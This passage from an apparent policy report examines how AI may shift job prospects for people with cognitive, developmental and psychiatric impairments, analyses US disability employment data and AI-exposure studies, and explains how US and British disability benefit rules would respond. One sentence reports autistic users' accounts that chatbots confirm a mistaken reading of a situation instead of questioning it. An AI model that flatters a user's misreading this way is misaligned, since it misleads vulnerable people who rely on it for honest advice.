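People with mild intellectual disabilities and good physical health have the most to gain from guidance. They can do many manual tasks but often have difficulty remembering the order of steps or reading instructions. The review *Artificial intelligence and occupational participation in Germany* lists a German project that is developing AI to translate work instructions and training materials into easy language.

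The trials show that guidance can improve these workers' accuracy and sometimes their speed, but they do not show that it helps more of them get ordinary jobs. Any gain in employment will probably be modest while employers can choose among many other applicants. Employment is likely to change little for people with severe intellectual disabilities.

### Dyslexia and ADHD

Dyslexia makes reading and spelling difficult without necessarily affecting a person's reasoning. AI is well suited to helping people with dyslexia because it can read a report aloud or correct the spelling in a letter, while the user can still judge whether the content makes sense. An electrician with dyslexia could take on jobs that involve more paperwork. A clerk with dyslexia could also work faster, but she may lose her job to automation.

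Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) makes it hard to start tasks, organize them and stay focused. Some people use chatbots to divide a daunting task into smaller ones. One chatbot, ADHD Companion, had been used in more than 10,000 conversations by the time *Autoethnographic Insights from Neurodivergent GAI "Power Users"* examined such tools. But if AI drafts documents and people check them for mistakes, the work may require more of the sustained attention that people with ADHD find difficult.

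Trials of Microsoft's Copilot assistant in the British civil service suggest that neurodiverse staff, a term that usually covers people with autism, ADHD or dyslexia, like using it. The Department for Business and Trade found that they were significantly more satisfied with Copilot than other users were, but found no evidence that the time saved had raised productivity. In *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial*, Arzilli, Lynch and Page estimated that staff at the Department for Work and Pensions saved 19 minutes a day. According to Civil Service World's *Copilot trial*, those with ADHD said it helped them focus in busy surroundings. These trials covered people who already had office jobs, so they do not show whether Copilot helps anyone get one.

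### Autism

Autistic people differ widely in ability, and those without an intellectual disability are the group in this section most at risk from the automation of desk work. Structured computer work can suit those who concentrate well, like clear rules and find small talk exhausting. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) notes that many autistic people work in information technology.

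*Equal Access, Unequal Gains?* (Sesari, Mogos and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2022 survey of more than 70,000 software developers, 4.3% described themselves as autistic and 0.4% had a motor impairment. If programming jobs disappear, far more autistic people than people with motor impairments could lose work.

AI may also automate structured desk jobs before those that depend on personal contact. Suppose that of 40 desk jobs, 20 are structured and 20 involve constant negotiation with clients. If AI eliminates 15 of the structured jobs and five of the others, desk employment halves, but a person who can do only the structured jobs loses three-quarters of her options.

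Most autistic programmers have no physical impairment, so in principle they could do manual work. Stocking shelves at night might suit some. But restaurant kitchens and care homes are loud and unpredictable, and workers there deal with people all day. In one study that Curry and colleagues cite, nearly a third of 315 autistic adults had been fired from a job. Among those who blamed their own performance for the firing, the difficulties had been steady rather than worsening, so an employer could have foreseen or accommodated them.

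AI can help autistic people with workplace communication. *NeuroBridge* (2025) describes research in which autistic workers preferred to get advice on this from language models rather than colleagues, because the models were available, neutral and private. Privacy matters because asking an employer for help usually means disclosing a diagnosis. The review *Workplace Accommodations and Employment Outcomes Among Employees With Autism* includes an Australian survey of 149 autistic adults. Only a quarter had received adjustments at work, partly because others feared disclosing their diagnosis. Those who had received adjustments had about three times the odds of being in suitable employment. For example, if half of autistic people without adjustments had suitable jobs, about three-quarters of those with adjustments would. The adjustments may not be the cause, however, because better employers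 may be more willing to make them.

However, Curry and colleagues cite reports from autistic users that chatbots can confirm a mistaken reading of a situation instead of questioning it. Chatbots also can't reduce the noise in an open-plan office. For autistic people in structured desk jobs, the harm from losing work is likely to outweigh the help from chatbots. Autistic people who already do manual work and struggle mainly with ambiguous messages from their boss could gain.

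Sesari and colleagues compared the public activity of 199 developers with disabilities, including autism, ADHD and dyslexia, before and after GitHub made its coding assistant free in December 2024. They found no general rise or fall in activity and no evidence that the change differed between groups. But they couldn't observe who used the assistant, and later AI systems can do much more of a programmer's job.

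### Brain injury

A brain injury can leave someone with most of their old knowledge but a poor memory for what they did ten minutes ago. Because such a person needs reminders more than explanations, step-by-step prompts may suit them better than they would suit someone who has never learned the job. A mechanic with this kind of injury could still recognize a worn brake pad while a headset kept track of which wheels were finished.

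People with a brain injury often also have fatigue, sensitivity to noise and physical impairments, and some don't notice their own mistakes. The guidance trials provide little evidence on this group. *Helping or Hindering* lists brain injury as a cause of cognitive disability, but none of its seven participants had that diagnosis. Age also matters, since a bookkeeper injured at 50 may lose her desk job to AI just as the injury makes it hard to learn another.

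### Depression and anxiety

Depression and anxiety usually do not stop a person from understanding a task, but they may make it hard to start it, work steadily or face other people. In the Dutch assembly experiment, workers with psychosocial disabilities needed a supervisor's help during the first assembly about half as often as workers with cognitive disabilities. The difference was just short of statistical significance, but it suggests that workers with psychosocial disabilities need less step-by-step guidance.

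AI can help people work despite psychiatric symptoms, for instance by drafting an email that an anxious employee has put off for a week, but it can do less about the symptoms themselves. An accountant with severe depression could lose more from automation than he gains from such help, because AI could automate the kind of graduate desk job he holds. If firms mainly cut jobs by hiring fewer people, someone who leaves work during an episode of depression may find no opening when he recovers, even though colleagues who stayed kept their jobs. The fear of losing a job can also make anxiety worse.

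People with cognitive, developmental and psychiatric impairments vary as much in education and occupation as other workers do, so no single prediction applies to all of them. Their exposure to AI depends more on their jobs than on their diagnoses, but interruptions to work make them more vulnerable when hiring slows.

### The status of intelligence

Intelligence brings people respect as well as pay, and some of the respect may remain if AI lowers the pay. Engines and cranes made physical strength less valuable to employers. People still admire strong athletes, but they have largely stopped looking down on office workers who can't lift a heavy sack. A similar change in attitudes to intelligence could help people with intellectual disabilities, even if people still admired brilliant mathematicians.

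Hadar Souval, Haber and colleagues (2025), in *Transforming Perceptions*, hope for a deeper change. Societies have often treated reasoning ability as a condition of personhood, meaning full moral standing, and have used this to deny rights to people with cognitive disabilities. Hadar Souval and colleagues suggest that machines with similar abilities could lead people to abandon that condition. One version of the argument is:

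1. If reasoning ability were enough to give a being full moral standing, a capable AI system would have it.
2. If moral standing also rose with reasoning ability, that system would matter more than a person with a severe intellectual disability.
3. Hardly anyone believes this.
4. Therefore moral standing does not depend on reasoning ability alone.

The argument does not establish that all people have equal standing. Someone who values intelligence can accept its conclusion but hold that moral standing also requires consciousness, which AI may lack, and that the more intelligent might still count for more among conscious beings. A stronger reason for equal standing is that people with intellectual disabilities can suffer, love others and care how their lives go, which was just as true before AI existed.

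Hadar Souval and colleagues also recognize that AI could raise the standard for what counts as normal, so that people who can't use it seem less capable than they do now.

Respect could also shift toward other qualities, helping some groups and hurting others. Once software writes most letters, readers will learn little about the sender from good spelling, which should help people with dyslexia. Employers may then rely more on interviews, where autistic and anxious people are often at a disadvantage. If people come to value warmth and reliability more than cleverness, some people with intellectual disabilities could gain respect even without a job.

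AI could also affect how much control people have over their own lives. Software might explain a lease simply enough for the man in Wikler's example to decide whether to sign it, and a court might then have less reason to appoint someone to decide for him. But relatives or officials might treat the software's recommendation as the decision, which would leave him with no more say than before.

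## What employment and hiring data show since 2022

If AI were already redistributing disadvantage, disabled people who depend on desk jobs would be losing work, and some people with cognitive limitations might be gaining it. The official monthly figures can't show whether this is happening because they treat disabled people as one group. They do show that employment among disabled people as a whole has not worsened since 2022. Two studies examine how disabled people's employment relates to their occupations' exposure to AI, but they reach different conclusions.

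### Employment and unemployment

Kessler Foundation, an American disability charity, and the University of New Hampshire publish the monthly National Trends in Disability Employment (nTIDE) reports, which draw on the monthly household survey and cover ages 16 to 64. According to Kessler Foundation (2026), the share of disabled people with jobs hardly changed between mid-2023 and late 2025, then reached a new high. It was 39.8% in November 2025 and 38.9% in December. Kessler Foundation reported in July that the share had fallen to 37.8% by May 2026, but in August it was back at 39.8%.

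Some of this movement is noise, because the survey's 60,000 households contain about 8,000 disabled people of working age, which gives each monthly figure a margin of error of at least one percentage point. The figures also aren't adjusted for seasonal hiring, so it is safer to compare the same month in different years. Kessler Foundation (2026) found that from August 2025 to August 2026, the share with jobs rose from 38.5% to 39.8% among disabled people and from 74.5% to 74.6% among non-disabled people.

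Employment may have risen further since. Knackstedt and Matthews (2026), in *Creating Accessible Career Connectivity for Learners with Disabilities in Higher Education*, cite official figures for the fall of 2026. They put the share of disabled people working or looking for work at 43.8%, and unemployment among them at 7.8%. If both figures cover ages 16 to 64, the share with jobs was

43.8% × (1 − 0.078) ≈ 40.4%.

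About half of the rise over the 2025 average of 38.1% reflects a fall in the number of disabled people aged 16 to 64 rather than an increase in the number with jobs. The August figures imply that there were 17.1 million disabled people in this age group, compared with an average of 17.4 million in 2025. If the group had stayed at 17.4 million, the 6.79 million who had jobs in August would have been 39.0% of it. Both counts have sampling error, so this estimate is uncertain.

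The unemployment data are less favorable. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment rate for people with a disability rose to 8.3 percent* (2026) reports that the rate rose from 7.5% in 2024 to 8.3% in 2025, its highest level since 2021. But unemployment also rose among people without disabilities, from 3.5% in 2022 to 4.1% in 2025, while the rate for disabled people rose from 7.6% to 8.3% over the same period. Disabled people have been about twice as likely as others to be unemployed every year since 2014 except 2020.

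Unemployment and employment can rise together, because people who start looking for work count as unemployed until they find it. In August 2026, a record 43.4% of disabled people had a job or were looking for one. Andrew Houtenville, an economist who works on the nTIDE reports, points to a cause unrelated to AI, rising prices, which put pressure on people living near the poverty line to find work.

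British figures are no more informative. In November 2026, Disability News Service complained that the government's annual publication had again failed to show how disabled people's position in the job market had changed over the year.

### Two studies of AI exposure

Burhan Ogut and Michelle Yin wrote both of the studies that relate disabled people's employment to AI exposure. The studies use American Community Survey records from 2015 to 2024 to estimate whether employment rates changed more after 2022 in occupations more exposed to AI. An occupation can have an employment rate because the survey records an occupation both for people who have a job and for people who had one in the previous five years.

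The estimates are in percentage points of employment per standard deviation of exposure. Suppose bookkeeping is one standard deviation more exposed than nursing. If the employment rate of disabled people rises by 2 points among bookkeepers and 1.1 points among nurses, the estimate is +0.9 percentage points.

In the first study, Ogut and Yin combined five exposure scores, four of which came from language models rating the tasks in each occupation. The estimate for disabled people is +0.888, or +1.101 without the pandemic years 2020 and 2021. For all workers it is −0.239. Disabled people were the only group whose gain in employment remained significant after the researchers corrected for testing 153 combinations of group and outcome.

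Disabled people's wages fell by about 1.9% per standard deviation of exposure, relative to less exposed occupations. The share who either had a job or were looking for one rose by 1.297 percentage points, while the share with a job rose by 0.888 points, so roughly a third of the additional people in the labor force were unemployed. Ogut and Yin suggest that AI tools may be serving as accommodations, but say their study design cannot establish the cause.

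*Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) tested exposure scores based on what people actually do with AI. Most of these scores use records of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, whose users are very unlike the workforce. Computing and mathematical occupations account for 32% of conversations in the consumer version of Claude but 3.4% of American jobs. Food preparation accounts for 0.7% of conversations and 8.8% of jobs.

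One score, the composite, combines Claude conversations with ratings of what AI could do. Yin and Ogut also recalculated it with each occupation weighted by its actual share of the workforce. The table shows five of their estimates, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the study's standard errors.

| Exposure score | Disabled people | Range | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite | +0.15 | −0.17 to +0.47 | −0.14 |
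| Composite, adjusted to the workforce | −0.10 | −0.46 to +0.26 | +0.02 |
| Consumer use of Claude | −0.52 | −0.83 to −0.21 | −0.19 |
| Business use of Claude | −0.17 | −0.46 to +0.11 | −0.15 |
| Microsoft Copilot | −0.12 | −0.40 to +0.17 | −0.16 |

Only the estimate based on consumer use of Claude is clearly different from zero for disabled people. (The study's discussion reverses the signs of this estimate and the composite one, but its results table gives them as shown here.) This estimate is still weak evidence that AI harmed disabled people more than others. The difference between −0.52 and −0.19 is barely significant, at about twice its standard error, and it is the largest loss among several comparisons.

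Even within the consumer data on Claude, the estimate depends on which release is used. For all workers, it is −0.12 with the earliest release and −0.22 with the latest, from February 2026. Both estimates use employment records from the same survey and years. The latest release describes who was using Claude more than a year after the employment data end.

### Why the two studies disagree

The studies define disability differently. The second counts anyone with at least one of the six functional limitations. The first uses four of them and seems to leave out difficulty seeing and hearing, so it would count a blind or deaf person with no other limitation as non-disabled.

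This difference is too small to explain the conflicting results. About 5.9% of people in the first study are disabled, compared with 7.5% in the second, so roughly a fifth of the disabled people in the second study would have only a sensory limitation. If the other four-fifths gained 0.888 points, those with only a sensory limitation would have had to lose almost six points per standard deviation, far more than any other effect in either study, to bring the average down to −0.52.

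The two studies differ in their statistical methods, the occupations they cover and their exposure scores, and the difference in scores probably matters most. The first study's scores describe what AI could do in a job, while most of the second study's scores also depend on who has chosen to use a particular product. The first kind of score is more useful for judging which jobs AI threatens. But a better exposure score does not separate the effects of AI from those of everything else that changed after 2022.

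### Remote work and earlier trends

Both studies use a difference-in-differences design, which assumes that more and less exposed occupations would have followed parallel trends without AI. Researchers usually test this by checking whether the occupations followed parallel trends beforehand, and in the first study they did not. Compared with 2022, each standard deviation of exposure was associated with employment 0.94 points higher in 2020 and 0.56 points higher in 2021, but an average of 0.35 points lower before 2020. More exposed occupations did better in the pandemic because many people in them could work from home.

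When Ogut and Yin analysed the data as if AI had arrived in 2019, they also found a significant "effect" on employment. Leaving out 2020 and 2021 changes the estimate for all workers from −0.239 to +0.042, which is indistinguishable from zero. The apparent job losses in occupations exposed to AI may therefore reflect only the end of the advantage those occupations had during the pandemic.

The estimate for disabled people becomes larger without those two years, so the pandemic advantage does not explain it. Remote work still could, because it continued after the pandemic. Bloom, Dahl and Rooth found that employment of people with physical and sensory limitations rose in occupations where home working spread, while their relative wages fell. Ogut and Yin found the same combination of more employment and lower wages in AI-exposed occupations, many of which people can do from home. Researchers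 could separate the effects of remote work and AI by comparing occupations that are equally easy to do remotely but differ in AI exposure.

The second study's results for its parallel trends test are inconsistent. According to the main discussion, none of the seven exposure scores failed, but in the robustness tables six did. The one that passed, the composite adjusted to the workforce, shows no clear effect on disabled people. That is the study's most defensible estimate, though its range includes both a loss of almost half a point and a gain of a quarter of a point.

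### Changes in who reports a disability

The first study's result could also arise even if no disabled person found a job or avoided losing one. Suppose that 1,000 people in an exposed occupation report a disability, and 740 of them are employed. The next year, 40 of their employed colleagues start reporting serious difficulty concentrating. The disabled group now has 1,040 members, 780 of them employed, so its employment rate has risen from 74% to 75%, a larger increase than the study's main estimate.

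Such changes would bias the study only if they were more common in exposed occupations, but this is plausible. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and students have become much more willing to describe themselves as disabled. Knackstedt and Matthews report that about 21% of American undergraduates now do so, nearly double the share two decades ago. They attribute the increase to greater confidence in disability identity, more self-advocacy and changes in health since the pandemic. Graduates who reported a disability in college may well report it in later surveys.

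Following the same people over time would avoid this problem. Researchers could define the group by the disabilities people reported in 2021, then see who still had a job in 2024. Some people's impairments would change in the meantime, but people who first reported a disability after 2021 could no longer raise the group's employment rate.

### People without a recent job

The survey records no occupation for people who have not worked in the past five years, so neither study includes them. In the second study's sample, 84% of people have jobs, compared with fewer than half of all disabled Americans of working age. The studies leave out most people with intellectual disabilities and many people who left work long ago because of an injury or illness.

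These gaps make the studies poor at detecting a drop in hiring, which seems to be the change most likely to have begun. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US traced the shortfall in white-collar jobs to reduced hiring rather than layoffs. If a blind graduate applies for office jobs for two years and gets none, she may never enter the sample. Employment among people who already had office jobs could stay high even while employers were hiring fewer newcomers.

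The survey also records only a person's current or latest occupation. If a disabled bookkeeper loses her job and becomes a cashier, she counts as an employed cashier. The data do not show that she lost an office job or took a pay cut.

Finally, the data end in 2024, when AI could do much less office work than it can now.

### How to look for differences between impairments

Neither study tests whether AI affects people with different impairments differently, so gains for one group could hide losses for another in their averages.

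The American Community Survey already records both occupations and the six limitations, so researchers could estimate the effect of exposure for each limitation separately. About 5.9% of the first study's 8.9 million records come from disabled people, which gives more than half a million records to divide. For each limitation, the useful estimate would be

The measure is the difference between two gaps. Each gap is the change in employment in more exposed occupations minus the change in less exposed occupations, and the gap for people without any limitation is subtracted from the gap for people with the limitation.

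If AI were redistributing disadvantage as expected, this number would be negative for people who have difficulty dressing or bathing, because they can do few of the jobs that remain. For people with cognitive limitations, researchers would also need to check whether manual employment has grown, since many who might benefit have never held an exposed job. Researchers would have to include people without a recent occupation and compare places or years with different demand for manual workers.

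The survey reaches roughly 1% of the population each year, so the 600,000 American workers who have difficulty dressing or bathing would provide about 6,000 records a year. If around 4% of them worked in computing, as among disabled workers generally, only about 240 of those records would come from people in the programmer's position. Several years of data might show a large loss of jobs among them but not a small one.

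Researchers could link medical or rehabilitation records to earnings to separate impairments that the survey's six questions group together. They could then repeat the New Jersey study of spinal cord injuries with recent data, and compare people injured before and after AI became common in offices. They would still need to analyze people who already had jobs when they were injured separately from people who were disabled in childhood.

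### Automated hiring

Hiring software can exclude disabled people from jobs that AI has not automated. Many employers use software to rank résumés, run online tests or score recorded interviews. A test that does not work with a screen reader can exclude a blind analyst who would have excelled at the job. A timed game that measures reaction speed can exclude someone who types with an eye tracker, and software that scores speech may misjudge a deaf applicant or someone who has had a stroke.

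The warehouse worker could face the same problem. If his employer closed and he applied to another warehouse, he might have to complete a long online questionnaire and not understand the questions, even though he could stack the boxes. Growth in manual jobs would then do little for him unless someone could help him apply or the employer let him show what he could do.

Human recruiters make unfair decisions too, and software can sometimes avoid them. A program that looks only at work samples doesn't know that an applicant uses a wheelchair, and a written interview may suit someone who stammers. But when many employers use the same product, its mistakes follow an applicant from one employer to the next. Suppose ten employers each give an applicant a 20% chance of an interview. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one interview is

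1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

If all ten use the same test and treat its result the same way, the chance is only 20%. In practice, employers use different products and pass marks, so the true figure would usually fall between the two.

An applicant can ask for another way to take a test, but this usually means revealing an impairment before meeting anyone at the firm. Knackstedt and Matthews describe a similar problem for students leaving school, where staff had arranged their support. In college and at work, these students have to identify themselves as disabled and ask for help, and fear of stigma discourages this. Applicants may also not know what a test measures, so they can't tell in advance whether they need an alternative.

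Automation affects how many jobs disabled people can do, and screening can block access to some of those that remain. In the earlier example with 100 jobs, AI cut the openings that a person with a physical limit could fill from 5 a year to 2.5. If inaccessible tests blocked two-fifths of those, only 1.5 would remain. More competition could make this worse, because a firm that receives 500 applications has more reason than one that receives 20 to let software reject most of them.

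Employment statistics cannot show whether a blind person is out of work because her job disappeared, a test screened her out or another applicant was better. Surveys of blind job seekers can show how often online applications fail to work with their equipment, but rejected applicants seldom know whether a person or a program made the decision.

Experiments could provide better evidence. Researchers often send employers pairs of fictitious résumés that differ in one detail, such as a mention of a disability, and count the replies. This can reveal bias in how an employer or its software ranks résumés, but not whether a hiring test is inaccessible, because fictitious applicants never take one. To find that out, researchers would need people with different impairments to take employers' tests and then try the work itself. If people who fail a test can do the job, the test is excluding qualified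 workers.

Employers could also count how many applicants drop out or fail at each stage of hiring, but most do not know which applicants are disabled. Knackstedt and Matthews found a serious lack of information about an earlier period, when disabled students seek internships, apprenticeships and career coaching before their first full-time job. These are common ways into office work, so a decline in them could reduce disabled graduates' chances of a career years before it affected the employment figures.

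## How disability benefits would respond

People who can't find work because of an impairment may apply for disability benefits. United States law counts adults as disabled only if an impairment prevents them from doing their previous work or any other substantial work that exists in significant numbers in the national economy, given their age, education and experience. The same back injury can therefore qualify someone for benefits in one economy but not in another, depending on which jobs exist.

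If AI eliminates desk jobs, more people should qualify for disability benefits. But the eligibility rules would adjust slowly, and they would help former manual workers more than former office workers.

### The five-step test

The Social Security Administration runs two programs that use the same test. Social Security Disability Insurance (SSDI) covers people who have worked long enough in jobs subject to payroll tax. Supplemental Security Income (SSI) supports people with very little income or savings, whatever their work record. The Congressional Research Service's *The Social Security Administration's Use of Occupational Information in Disability Determinations* (2025) sets out the steps:

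1. Officials refuse anyone who earns more than a set amount, which was $1,620 a month for most people in 2025.
2. They refuse anyone without a severe, medically diagnosed impairment that will last at least a year or end in death.
3. They accept anyone whose impairment matches, or is as serious as, one on an official list.
4. They refuse anyone who can still do a job they held in the past five years.
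5. They refuse anyone who could do other work that exists in significant numbers, and accept everyone else.

The programmer with quadriplegia is ineligible at step 1 while she earns a good salary. If she lost her job, she would almost certainly qualify at step 3, even if many desk jobs remained, and she would not have to prove that AI had eliminated her occupation. Her benefit would replace only part of her salary.

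Step 5 matters most for people with less severe impairments. In 2022 it accounted for 47% of SSDI approvals and 36% of refusals. Officials first estimate the most a person can still do for eight hours a day, five days a week, then compare that estimate with the demands of existing jobs.

Under the Social Security Administration's *§ 404.1566. Work which exists in the national economy*, it makes no difference whether the jobs an applicant can do are nearby, have vacancies or would go to the applicant. Employers' hiring practices and technological change in the applicant's own industry aren't grounds for benefits either. Competition from displaced office workers therefore wouldn't help a disabled applicant qualify, even if it left them unable to find work. The jobs they can do would have to disappear, or survive only in very small numbers in a few places.

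### Why sedentary jobs matter

Officials classify work by the strength it takes. The lightest class, sedentary work, involves mostly sitting and lifting no more than 10 pounds. They presume that anyone strong enough for a heavier class can also manage the lighter ones, so for many people with physical impairments, sedentary jobs are the only remaining reason to refuse a benefit.

The Social Security Administration's *Appendix 2 to Subpart P of Part 404* contains tables, known as the grids, that combine strength with age, education and experience. These are the results for people who can do only sedentary work, have no more than a high school education and have not recently trained for a skilled job:

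| Age | Has skills that transfer to sedentary work | Has no such skills |
|---|---|---|
| 18–44 | Refused | Refused |
| 45–49 | Refused | Refused, except unskilled people who can't read or write |
| 50–54 | Refused | Accepted |
| 55 and over | Refused | Accepted |

The age limits, which reflect an assumption that older people find it harder to change occupation, can decide a case. ProPublica describes a sewage worker named Tincher who lost a leg below the knee after an infection. The agency refused him benefits, partly because he was 48. Nearly 80% of disabled workers on SSDI are 50 or older, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities.

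The refusals of younger applicants rest on the assumption that the economy contains about 200 unskilled sedentary occupations, a count from a 1966 publication. If an applicant fits a row of the grids exactly, officials decide the case by that row and don't have to name a job the person could do. In other cases they use the grids as a guide and can usually justify a refusal by naming three suitable occupations.

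Some people can't do even the full range of sedentary work. Newsroom America's *Social Security Updates Disability and Appeals Policy Instructions* (2026) reports that the Social Security Administration reorganized its instructions for these cases on October 28. Officials must judge whether a person's additional limits reduce the range of possible jobs slightly or significantly. Under a 1996 ruling still in force, difficulty handling small objects with both hands reduces that range significantly, because most unskilled sedentary jobs require workers to handle such objects.

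### A builder with a back injury

Suppose a builder with a high school diploma injures his back at 50. He used to run a small crew, price jobs and order materials. He can now lift no more than 10 pounds and sit for most of the day. His impairment is severe but not on the official list, and he can no longer build. At step 5, officials decide that his skills would transfer to desk jobs such as estimating costs or dispatching repair crews, so they refuse him benefits. A bricklayer of the same age with the same injury who had never done any paperwork would qualify.

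If AI eliminated the estimating and dispatching jobs, the builder's skills would no longer transfer to any work he could do. He would move to the right-hand column of the table and qualify, even if unskilled sedentary jobs survived. Under the grids, officials would still have to refuse a 40-year-old with the same injury, even if every sedentary job had vanished, until the agency rewrote the grids or a court intervened.

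The builder might also have to wait for benefits until nearly all the jobs had gone, because the agency has never defined "significant numbers". In 2014 a federal appeals court accepted 25,000 jobs nationwide as enough, though it said the case was close. Suppose 400,000 jobs suit the builder and AI eliminates 90% of them. The remaining 40,000 could still justify a refusal. If one in ten of those fell vacant each year, he would be competing for 4,000 openings a year nationwide.

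### Outdated job data

Officials can respond to the loss of these jobs only if they have data on it. Their main source is the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, which lists more than 12,000 occupations. The Labor Department last updated it in 1991, and most entries date from 1977. In June 2024 the Social Security Administration identified 114 of the occupations, including reptile farmer, as too rare to count as available work, and began to require stronger evidence before counting 13 others, including nut sorter and addresser.

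If AI eliminated estimating clerk jobs in 2028 and the directory still listed them in 2035, officials could go on denying benefits to builders because they could do jobs that no longer existed. An applicant can appeal, and an expert can testify about the current labor market, but Vu and Yin cite a 2011 estimate that people who appealed to a hearing waited an average of two years and three months. Applicants can't earn more than the limit while they wait.

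Old data can also help applicants, because officials may overlook newer jobs that the applicants could do. The agency has spent more than $300 million on newer data to replace it. The Congressional Research Service expects that using the new data would make some people eligible and others ineligible. The replacement became part of a larger plan to change the eligibility rules. Nextgov's *SSA abandons planned disability program overhaul expected to cut benefits for thousands* (2025) reports that officials told a disability advocate they had dropped the plan. The Empire Justice Center's *SSA Announces Its 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the plan is also missing from the agency's July 2026 list of forthcoming rules.

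Advocates had opposed the plan because it reportedly would have made it harder for older workers to qualify. Dropping it protects those workers now, but it also keeps a directory whose listings of desk jobs could later be used against their claims, even after those jobs have disappeared.

Even the replacement could lag behind AI. Its job descriptions would come from a Bureau of Labor Statistics survey whose current round began in fiscal year 2023 and will take eight years. A separate survey reports the number of people in each occupation every year. The agency could therefore learn fairly quickly that jobs in estimating were disappearing, but more slowly that the remaining ones had become harder or easier.

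### A worker with an intellectual disability

Suppose the warehouse worker loses his job and applies for benefits. Someone with a severe intellectual disability would normally qualify at step 3, but his disability is mild. Officials find that he is strong and can follow simple instructions. The grids don't settle cases that involve only mental limits, so the officials name three occupations he could do, perhaps cleaning, packing and washing dishes, and refuse his claim.

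The loss of desk jobs would not change the decision about the warehouse worker, because officials never expected him to do a desk job. AI could leave him without work if employers preferred former clerks, but he would not become eligible for benefits. The builder could also be left without work, but would become eligible because suitable jobs had disappeared.

The directory is especially poor at describing what the warehouse worker finds hard, because it lists physical demands but omits many mental ones, such as how often a worker must cope with a change of plan. The newer survey covers mental demands.

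Software that guides workers through a job could also affect his claim. As the Supreme Court explained in *Cleveland v. Policy Management Systems* (1999), the agency doesn't consider whether an employer could accommodate an applicant. A headset with this software therefore shouldn't count against him if an employer would have to provide it specially for him. But if warehouses gave every worker a headset, officials might treat it as part of the ordinary job and conclude that he could do more jobs than before. He could then become ineligible even if the headset had not yet helped him get hired.

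### The British test

Britain assesses what people can do without considering which jobs exist. Universal Credit is the main means-tested benefit, and people who claim it on health grounds usually take the Work Capability Assessment. Assessors give points for difficulty with a fixed list of activities, and a claimant with 15 points does not have to look for work. Claimants who meet stricter criteria also get extra money.

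The builder would get 9 points if he usually couldn't stay at a workstation for more than half an hour, and 6 if he couldn't walk more than 200 meters without stopping. That makes 15, so he would pass. If he could stay at the workstation for up to an hour, he would get only 6 points for that activity and fail with 12. A person with an intellectual disability would get 9 points if he couldn't learn anything harder than a simple task, such as setting an alarm clock.

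These scores would be the same whether AI had eliminated every office job or none. British officials therefore don't need a directory of occupations, but they also can't consider that the builder has fewer jobs open to him than before. Claims could still rise, because people who had managed to work despite an impairment might apply after losing their jobs.

In 2025 the British government announced that it would abolish this assessment. It planned to base the extra payment on the test for a separate disability benefit, Personal Independence Payment. That test covers activities such as washing and preparing food, so eligibility would depend even less on work.

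### Robots and disability claims

Studies of industrial robots disagree about whether automation moves people onto disability benefits. *Robots and Non-Participation* (Di Giacomo and Lerch, 2026) found that each additional robot in the United States pushed four workers out of the labor force between 1993 and 2014. In heavily automated regions, people left through early retirement or disability insurance. An earlier version of the research found that 10.5% of those who left received disability benefits, or about 0.4 people per robot, and nearly 40% retired early.

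By contrast, Altindag and colleagues found in Social Security records for 2004 to 2016 that each additional robot per thousand workers lowered SSDI applications by about 8 per 100,000 working-age residents. The average area gained 2.32 robots per thousand workers, which implies about 19 fewer applications per 100,000 working-age residents.

The difference in period is the most convincing explanation. Altindag and colleagues found that robots reduced employment in the early years, had almost no effect around 2010 and increased it afterward. Applications did not fall in periods ending in 2013 but clearly fell in every period ending in 2015 or later. Chung and Lee (2023), in *The Evolving Impact of Robots on Jobs*, also found that the effect on employment changed from negative to positive between 2005 and 2016, mainly because of the car industry. Di Giacomo and Lerch's data cover more of the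 years when robots were eliminating jobs and end just before the decline in applications becomes clear.

The studies also measure different things. Di Giacomo and Lerch count people who receive benefits, while Altindag and colleagues count applications, including unsuccessful ones. Suppose layoffs lead 100 people in a town to join the program each year, while 60 leave it. If the number joining later falls to 80, new claims fall, but the number of recipients still grows by 20 a year. Few recipients return to work, so an early wave of layoffs can keep the total high for a long time.

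Robots may also have prevented some of the injuries that lead to claims. *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* found that a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to robots reduced annual injuries by about 1.2 per 100 American workers. In Germany, a similar increase reduced disability by 5%. But deaths from drugs and alcohol and mental health problems both rose in the American areas with more robots, so the overall effect on health is unclear.

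No study has yet compared applications and benefit receipt over the same years with the same method. Such a comparison would show how much each explanation matters. The age pattern is also uncertain. Altindag and colleagues found the largest decline among people aged 55 to 64, but *Automation and SSDI Applications*, an earlier version of their paper that covers 2005 to 2019, shows it among those aged 35 to 54.

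AI seems more likely than robots to increase disability benefit claims. Robots took over heavy work that injures people, whereas AI is taking over desk work, which injures far fewer people and gives some injured manual workers another way to earn a living. But the robot studies suggest that any increase could reverse if employment later recovered.

### Displaced office workers

If AI puts millions of office workers out of work, some will probably apply for disability benefits, which can last for decades, while American unemployment benefits usually end within six months. Applicants without a diagnosed impairment would fail at step 2, but many office workers have conditions they managed while employed. A 57-year-old bookkeeper with arthritis and mild depression who loses her job to software might have serious enough conditions to pass step 2, but she would fail at step 4 because she can still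 keep books.

A bookkeeper who could still do her old job would be refused benefits even if hardly any bookkeeping jobs remained, because officials consider whether work exists in significant numbers only at step 5. The Supreme Court upheld this rule in *Barnhart v. Thomas* (2003). The agency had refused benefits to a woman whose job as an elevator operator had been eliminated, because she could still operate an elevator. The Court ruled that the agency did not have to check whether such jobs still existed.

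A job stops counting as previous work after five years, but by then the bookkeeper's SSDI coverage would usually be about to lapse, because it depends on recent employment. She might be able to claim only SSI, and not even that if she had savings or a husband with a good income.

These rules would stop many displaced office workers from getting benefits, but not from applying. Altindag and colleagues cite an estimate that the recession that began in 2007 led to nearly a million additional SSDI applications, of which 41.8% succeeded. The expected cost was about $100,600 per application, counting future benefits, Medicare and processing. If AI led to a million more applications with the same success rate, the eventual cost would be about $100 billion. If only half as many succeeded, it would be a little over $50 billion. Payroll taxes pay for most of SSDI, so the program's revenue would also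 fall if fewer people had jobs.

Some of the cost could persist after the labor market recovered. According to research that Vu and Yin cite, applicants who narrowly qualified for SSDI would have been 28 percentage points more likely to have a job two years later if they had been refused. A person who joined the program during a temporary slump might therefore never return to work.

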